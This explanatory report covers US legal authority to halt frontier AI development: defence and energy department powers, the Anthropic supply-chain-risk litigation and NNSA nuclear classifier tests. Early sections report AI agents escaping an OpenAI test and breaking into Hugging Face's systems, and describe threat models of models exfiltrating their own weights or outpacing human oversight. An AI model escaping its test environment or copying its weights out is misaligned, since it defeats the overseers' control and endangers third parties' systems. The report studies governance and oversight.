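# Which government agencies should be able to stop dangerous AI development, and how defence and energy departments differ

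## What it takes for a government to intervene in AI development

Governments intervene in AI development when they inspect, restrict or halt the work of companies that build AI. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States. The strongest tool under discussion is the stop order, a binding government order to pause, restrict or shut down a model's training, internal use or release.

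Which agency should have the power to stop AI development became a practical question in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, with tools such as a web browser) escaped a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As of early December, Congress had passed no law that lets an agency stop AI development. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. It found no American instrument written for AI that confers a power to halt a running system.

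Bills that would change this are waiting in committee. One, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to the entry *US HB9925* (2026) on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January, but the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and the accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary.

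### Weights, training, internal use and release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. To train a model, the developer runs data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

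During training, the model exists only on machines that the developer owns or rents. Internal use begins when the company's staff or automated systems start using the model. Release, or deployment, happens when outsiders get access, either through an online interface while the developer keeps the weights, or because the developer publishes the weights. Published weights are nearly impossible to recall, because copies spread quickly and, as Perez points out, further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

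A legal power over a model's release may not cover what happens before release. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. An agency that could stop only this kind of deployment could not act on a model used only by its maker. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen this problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use".

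A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower. It covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, which came days before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains why the stages before release matter. A thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or the developer's own staff could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model might copy its weights out of the company's computers before training was complete, or speed up AI research until humans could no longer follow it. She described these as possibilities. Ten months later, agents in an internal test reached the open internet.

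### The six steps of an intervention

Someone has to detect that a model or a training run may be dangerous, assess how serious the danger is, decide what to do, carry it out, review the decision, and end the intervention once the danger has passed.

Perez uses the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of government intervention and finds nothing comparable in AI governance. Two crashes exposed the danger. Within days of the second, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order that barred American operators from flying the aircraft. It acted on preliminary evidence, before any finding of cause. The order took effect immediately on 13 March 2019, though planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. It set no date for the fleet's return. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed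 before flying again. The return to service involved new software, new pilot training and recertification.

The FAA could issue a stop order first and answer to a court later. This is after-the-fact review, the usual arrangement for American regulators with stop powers. Workplace safety law requires prior review, in which the check, usually by a judge, comes before the order takes effect. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory may only warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the labour secretary ask a court to intervene. The Clean Air Act combines the two approaches. The environmental regulator may sue to restrain a polluter immediately and, where a lawsuit is not practicable, may issue an order that takes effect without a court for up to sixty days.

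Jurisdiction is an agency's legal power to act on a given subject, person or activity. Different bodies can therefore have jurisdiction over different steps of an intervention. In the factory, an inspector detects and assesses, while a judge decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would monitor the largest developers and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who would decide whether to issue an order. A court in Washington would review the order, and the secretary would have to rescind it once the stated conditions were met.

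A government needs to understand an AI system to stop it safely. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec followed a railway's instructions and shut down a burning locomotive that was supplying the air brakes of a parked oil train. The air leaked out, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, killing forty-seven people. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task on a bank's or hospital's computers could also leave those systems in a worse state than before the task began, and most of the people who know how to wind down such a task work for the developer or its customer.

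Judicial review is a limited check because a court can strike down one order to stop an activity and leave the agency free to issue another. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one to the same effect. An appeals court later held that the department was not in contempt, because the judge's injunction covered only the first moratorium.

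### The ladder of actions

What an agency decides to do can be mild or drastic. In rough order of severity, the options are these:

1. Demand information. An executive order of 2023 required companies training models above a set amount of computing to notify the government and disclose the results of safety tests. Even so, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it never obliged them to run particular tests or to report particular capabilities.
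2. Require testing. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process to test and verify models, led by the Commerce Department's standards institute, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
3. Require a licence, so that a company may not proceed until an agency approves. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval gates at the start of training, at the release of weights and at the opening of an online interface. They borrow from the certification of aircraft, the staged trials of new drugs, and nuclear law, under which a reactor needs one permit to be built and another to run.
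4. Restrict access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models.
5. Pause training. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.
6. Shut down a model that is already running. Deletion is the permanent form. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built on images it had collected without proper consent, though the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that the models were gone.
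7. Take control of the weights or the computers. At the extreme, the government would run frontier development itself as a single project.

The levels of intervention overlap more in practice than in theory. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it responded to an order to restrict access by withdrawing both models from everyone. The lower levels also support the higher ones, because an agency that has never seen a developer's test results will struggle to justify a pause to a judge.

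### Where an agency's power comes from

An American agency can do only what the law authorises it to do. Usually a statute gives a power directly to the agency or its head, as aviation law does for the FAA. Sometimes Congress gives a power to the President, who delegates it to a department. For example, the Arms Export Control Act authorises the President to control exports of defence articles. In the 1990s the State Department applied the licensing rules issued under that Act to a researcher who wanted to publish encryption software.

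The government could also declare an emergency, but that mostly lets it use powers Congress wrote in advance. Mark and Scher acknowledge that emergency law might permit restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. Senator Sanders said in early December that AI development should count as one. After a declaration, the government would still have to show that an emergency statute covers training a model.

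Contracts are the weakest source of government leverage and the easiest to use. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed a model under protest at the government's request. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. These agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and only on the terms those companies accept.

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the President power over that company. In 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. The 2023 reporting requirement was based on a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the executive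 direct private production and gather industrial information for national defence. The requirement still lapsed when the next president revoked the order that imposed it in January 2025. The executive order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

Commentators disagree about how far existing statutes let the government intervene in AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, read literally, would let the President control the distribution of computing power and compel companies to accept defence contracts, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Mark and Scher are more doubtful about old laws in general. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming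 a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress, and they conclude that approval gates for AI need new legislation. The June order against Anthropic shows that the executive can still act on older authority, but it did not produce a court ruling on whether that authority was enough.

New legislation would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher think this protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would accept a licensing scheme with proper procedural safeguards. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. These are forecasts, and courts have not settled how far software counts as speech.

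### The candidates, and how to compare them

The Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) buys AI for the armed forces and can set terms for what it buys. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the nuclear weapons complex. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology and houses the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would receive incident reports and could order a slowdown or shutdown. Before acting, it would have to consult the intelligence agencies, which follow foreign AI programmes and attempts to steal American technology. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar,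 Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill envisions a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Five criteria help to choose among them: technical skill, legal power, speed, freedom from conflicting aims, and accountability.

Stopping an AI system takes both legal authority and technical means, and either can be missing without the other. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the gap was usually legal authority for frauds, deepfakes and biased scoring, and technical means for vehicles, robots and other systems that act autonomously. The finding about autonomous systems is more relevant to frontier models but also less certain, because truly autonomous cases were rare in the data and the two language models that coded the incidents agreed on whether a stop was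 feasible only about 60% of the time.

How quickly an agency can intervene depends on how much it must do first. The FAA needed days because it already had emergency power in law. A new AI regulator would first have to write rules, and the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for the main ones. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow to keep up with AI progress, and Perez thinks courts and agencies are least effective against a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

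An agency that buys a technology, promotes its sale or wants to win a race with it has reasons to keep it running. The Commerce Department, for example, both promotes and polices American exports. In November 2026, members of both parties criticised the administration's policing of AI chip sales to China, and licensing records showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of those chips had shipped by May.

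Accountability means that someone outside the agency, such as a court, Congress or ultimately voters, can demand its reasons and overrule it. This matters when the agency stops development as well as when it fails to, because a mistaken stop also does lasting damage. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

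## What the defence department can do, and what it may not do

The defence department has considerable power over companies that sell to it but very little over others. It can set the terms on which it buys AI, exclude a supplier from military work and make a company fill its orders first. No statute lets it order a private developer to stop training a model. In 2026 it used or threatened to use almost all of its powers against Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. The lawsuits that followed are the best evidence of how far those powers extend.

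### Contract terms

Contracting officers, who have written authority to commit government money, sign the department's contracts and can end them. They don't have to find that a product is dangerous first, because the government can normally cancel a contract for its own convenience. The company can claim costs it has already incurred, but it cannot make the department keep buying.

A contract can require safety tests, protection for model weights or access for inspectors, but it can also remove safeguards. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

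Either way, the terms apply only to the government's own purchases. In early March the NNSA sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders, which suspended its work for the agency but left the company free to develop its models.

### Supply-chain risk designations

A supply-chain risk designation bars or limits a company's products in government or defence contracts on security grounds. Two statutes authorise it.

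Congress passed section 3252 of the military code (10 U.S.C. 3252) out of concern that a globalised computer industry left the armed forces open to tampered parts. The defence secretary can sign a designation when there is a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as a computer system for intelligence, military command or weapons. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

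An excluded company may not supply those systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The statute provides no hearing beforehand. Anthropic's exclusion took effect immediately, although the company had thirty days to appeal to the department and could also sue. The Justice Department told the court that, despite the designation, defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as the law firm Wiley reports in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

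The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA, at 41 U.S.C. 4713) covers purchasing across the government. The head of any agency can authorize action on that agency's contracts, and the risk may come from any person, adversary or not. The agency normally gives the company notice and thirty days to respond before acting, but in an urgent case it may act first. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the legal site Mondaq. A FASCSA designation could also spread to the civilian government after a review by several agencies, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

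### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives powers to the President, who delegates them to departments. Most of these powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing the Act. Three of the Act's powers matter for AI.

A priority order requires a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other work. An authorised official marks the contract with a priority rating, and the contract must serve a programme that the government has found necessary for national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and it can ask the Commerce Department for an exception.

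Allocation lets the President direct where materials, services and facilities go. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion that the Act could produce a de facto ban on private frontier training depends on this power. Because the required findings concern shortage, a shortage of AI chips would support them better than evidence that a model is dangerous.

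The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, the only one of the three powers that an administration has used to regulate frontier AI. The 2023 reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covered the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour such as help with biological weapons or self-replication. The Commerce Department collected the reports, which gave officials some warning of what companies were developing but no power to stop it. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when the requirement lapsed four months later.

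Commerce had this job because a 2012 executive order divides the Act's priority and allocation powers by type of resource. The order gives food to the agriculture department, energy to the energy department, medical resources to the health department, civil transport to the transportation department and water to the defence department. Commerce has everything else, which would include AI chips and computing services. The defence secretary decides which military programmes qualify for priority, and Commerce lets the defence department place priority orders for them. If the government rationed computing power, Commerce would run the scheme and the defence department would be the main customer.

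### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The defence department vetted Anthropic for eighteen months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude.

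In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

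The department believed that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The department also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

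On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth never issued such an order, so no court had to decide whether unrestricted Claude was something Anthropic already supplied or a new product it could decline to make.

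Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as defence. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also hold Pentagon contracts. Read literally, Hegseth's ban could have cut Anthropic off from the computers it uses to train its models, which would have come close to a stop order. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

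The formal letters, dated 3 March, invoked both section 3252 and FASCSA. No American company had previously been designated a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

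### What the courts decided

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read the statute as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open argument over contract terms. She also found little evidence of danger. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the department and its contractors test each new model before using it.

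The government changed its explanation during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. In later filings, the government instead cited the risk that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

The procedure was also faulty. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Nothing in the record showed that officials had weighed milder measures. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

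Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because of the company's public statements, and that judges should defer to the military's predictions about supply-chain risk. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security and that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found that this did not justify the wider penalties.

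The D.C. Circuit, which heard the FASCSA case, was more favourable to the department. In April it declined to suspend the designation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion depended on the word "manipulate", because FASCSA covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to disrupt its function. The judges in the majority reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are noble. They said this was compatible with Lin's ruling because section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and FASCSA does not. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that FASCSA does not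 treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military already had, and it could not. Katsas considered the refusals that Anthropic trains into the model, which remain after delivery. An army that depends on a model has good reason to worry about unexpected refusals, whatever the supplier's motives, but the department could have addressed this by testing Claude and declining to buy it.

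Every major frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting the company, arguing that no developer can promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

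Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when congressional records point to a different kind of threat. Foretek (2026) notes in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump supports the department and cites Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models.

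On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the department may keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

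### Why these tools do not make a model safe

The department can use its powers to secure supplies for the military or to exclude a supplier. Neither supply-chain statute requires an assessment of whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and neither sets out what a developer would have to fix before the government lifted the measure. In the Anthropic dispute, the department used its powers against a company that wanted more restrictions on its model.

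Exclusion also does not stop a company from developing AI. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with advanced cyber capabilities. News reports soon afterwards indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the defence department, had begun to use it. When the government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, it most likely relied on the Commerce Department's export powers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

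The threat of exclusion can still pressure a developer. Anthropic expected to lose at least half of its defence-related revenue if the measures stood. That pressure depends on how much a company sells to the government and its contractors, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

### Soldiers and domestic law enforcement

If a developer defied a stop order, someone might have to enter a data centre and switch off the machines. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars soldiers from doing this. It makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. To decide whether a use of troops broke the Act, courts have asked whether the troops took a direct part in searches, seizures or arrests, or exercised compulsory power over civilians. The Act does not apply to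 the Coast Guard or to National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

The Act does not restrict contracts or designations, because signing them involves no troops. It also would not prevent Congress from giving the defence secretary the power to issue stop orders, which federal marshals or the FBI could then enforce.

Congress has written several exceptions. The Insurrection Act lets the President send troops to suppress an insurrection at a state's request. He may also act without a request when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Act would be hard to apply to a company that ignored an order while the courts were open. Other statutes let the attorney general ask for military help in emergencies involving nuclear material or chemical and biological weapons. An attack with a pathogen designed by AI might qualify,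 but a dangerous training run would not.

Most domestic military help is support to civilian authorities. A civilian agency asks for help, the department checks that the request is lawful and affordable, and the civilian agency stays in charge. The military can lend equipment, share information and give expert advice. If a disaster leaves no time to consult Washington, a local commander may respond to a civilian request to save lives or prevent great property damage. The department's directive does not let commanders use this authority to regulate or compel civilians. After an AI-driven cyberattack, a commander could send engineers to help a hospital restore its network, but could not order the AI's developer to shut down the model.

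### The NSA and Cyber Command

The NSA works under different rules from the rest of the department. Its signals-intelligence staff intercept foreign communications, and surveillance law generally requires them to get a court order before targeting someone inside the United States. They might discover that a foreign government had stolen a model's weights or planned to. The government could then warn the developer, but the NSA could not order the developer to stop work.

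The NSA's cybersecurity staff protect classified and military computer systems. They can direct other agencies to fix weaknesses in those systems and can advise private companies. The agency also takes part in classified testing of AI models.

US Cyber Command is a military command separate from the NSA, though the NSA's director has traditionally led both. With proper authorisation, it could disable a server abroad that held stolen model weights, but the FBI would normally handle a server in Virginia. The NSA also answers to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who became the White House's AI czar in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

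### Should defence be the lead agency?

One argument for giving the defence department the lead is its speed. It has staff on duty at all hours and a clear chain of command. Hegseth went from ultimatum to public ban in three days and signed the formal designation four days after that. But the haste helped make the section 3252 designation unlawful, because he announced his decision before officials had written the assessment meant to justify it. A stop order would need both a fast decision and evidence strong enough to withstand a court challenge.

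The need for secrecy is a more persuasive argument for involving the defence department. Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon may be dangerous to publish, and the department has cleared staff and secure facilities to handle it. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Anthropic case, the government put its whole administrative record on the public docket, which allowed a judge to see how thin it was. Outsiders would have much less to examine if a stop order rested on classified tests.

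The department's strongest claim to a role is in preventing foreign theft of model weights. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, found that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. The NSA and Cyber Command have skills that civilian regulators would struggle to match, and could protect weights and trace attackers while another agency held the power to stop development.

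The objections to giving the department that power are more serious. The department is a major customer for frontier models and wants them to be as capable as possible, so it may see safeguards as defects. At the meeting where he threatened Anthropic, Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

Widening military power at home is also risky. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops in Los Angeles during immigration enforcement, though an appeals court suspended his order while the government appealed. Stopping AI development need not involve soldiers, but the power to do so would give the defence secretary control over a civilian industry. Congress could require the officials who judge a model's risks to work separately from those who buy it, but both groups would still answer to the secretary.

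## What the energy department can do, and the bill that would put it in charge

The Department of Energy is a civilian agency with some of the defence department's advantages. It employs scientists cleared for nuclear secrets, it has secure buildings and computers, and its National Nuclear Security Administration has already tested AI models for nuclear risk. In September 2025 two senators proposed requiring developers of the largest models to take part in testing by the department before releasing them. But the department currently has few powers over private AI companies, and it builds and promotes AI itself.

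### Why a department for energy is a candidate

The department grew out of the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. It has seventeen national laboratories, and three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear warheads for the NNSA. Contractors, mostly universities and companies, run all but one of the seventeen. These contractors can set pay more freely than a government office can, which helps them compete with frontier developers for staff.

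After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories turned to computer simulation to check that ageing warheads would still work. That gave them some of the world's largest supercomputers, as well as engineers who can run such machines on networks cut off from the internet. Large AI models need similar machines. In August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network.

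The laboratories also have knowledge that developers lack. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model can help someone design a warhead, and officials may not share that answer with company staff who lack clearance. In October 2024, President Biden called on the energy department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

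Limited funding is one of the department's weaknesses. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for thirty years, but that industry now invests far more in AI. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes him as saying, "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace." The laboratories can test a frontier model that a company lends them, but would struggle to build their own for comparison.

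### What the NNSA's tests found

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Its staff spent a year red-teaming them for nuclear weapons risks in a secure environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the first round, according to Firstpost, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer.

The work did produce a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations as they happen. Anthropic built it using a list the NNSA wrote of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. They tested the classifier on artificial prompts, because Anthropic could not show the government its users' chats and the NNSA could not share everything it knew. The NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated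 hundreds more from them, and the NNSA checked the labels.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, because the missed prompts made up 5.2% of the harmful ones and 3.8% of the total. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In a set of 300, about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless nuclear conversations could still label all 80 correctly by chance.

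The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. It flagged people discussing news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed another tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, to identify these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the exercise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument is a good reason not to treat the classifier's score as a measure of danger. But some dangerous nuclear information can be pieced together from public sources, as the government argued in court in 1979.

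The testing was voluntary and depended on good relations between the company and the government. Those relations had broken down by the time the NNSA issued its stop-work orders in March 2026.

### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

The department's main legal power over private information comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category until the government removes it.

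Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". On the government's reading, someone who works out a bomb design alone from library books has created Restricted Data and may not freely share it. The Act makes it a crime to disclose such data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. When the department judges that someone is about to break the Act, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. The department cannot issue the order itself, which makes this a form of prior review.

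The government tried this in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used interviews and unclassified material to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. When the magazine asked the energy department to check the article's accuracy, the department replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

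In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He reasoned that mistakenly blocking the article would harm free speech, but mistakenly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment.

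No court has decided a case about an AI model under the Act, so how it would apply is speculative. It would most plausibly be used to block a model's release. If the NNSA showed that a model reliably gave users the details of a workable warhead, the attorney general could argue that releasing the model would disclose Restricted Data. The developer could answer that weights are not data about weapons, or that it had no reason to expect harm. It could also install a filter and ask the judge to lift any injunction.

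A training run would be harder to stop. Training discloses nothing to the public, so the government would have to argue that the finished model would reveal secrets to the developer's own uncleared staff. Even if a judge accepted this argument, the Act would not cover a model whose danger lay in hacking, biology or escape from human control. The Act therefore probably gives the department no lawful way to halt an ordinary training run. The department has much more control over a model trained on the department's classified data, because it owns the data and decides who may use them.

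*The Progressive* case also shows how quickly an injunction can lose its value. The order bound only the magazine and people connected with it, and one letter from an outsider made it pointless. An order against one developer would have the same weakness if another company had already published the weights of a similar model.

### Emergency electricity orders

A large training run can use as much electricity as a town, and the energy secretary has emergency powers over electricity. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the secretary can require temporary connections between power systems and order companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity. The secretary can use this power, without notice or a hearing, in wartime or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". An order that conflicts with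 environmental law expires after ninety days at most, but the secretary can renew it.

The department uses this power to keep electricity flowing. In May 2025 it ordered a Michigan coal plant that was due to close within days to stay open, and it has since renewed the order. During a winter storm in January 2026 it authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres to reduce strain on the system.

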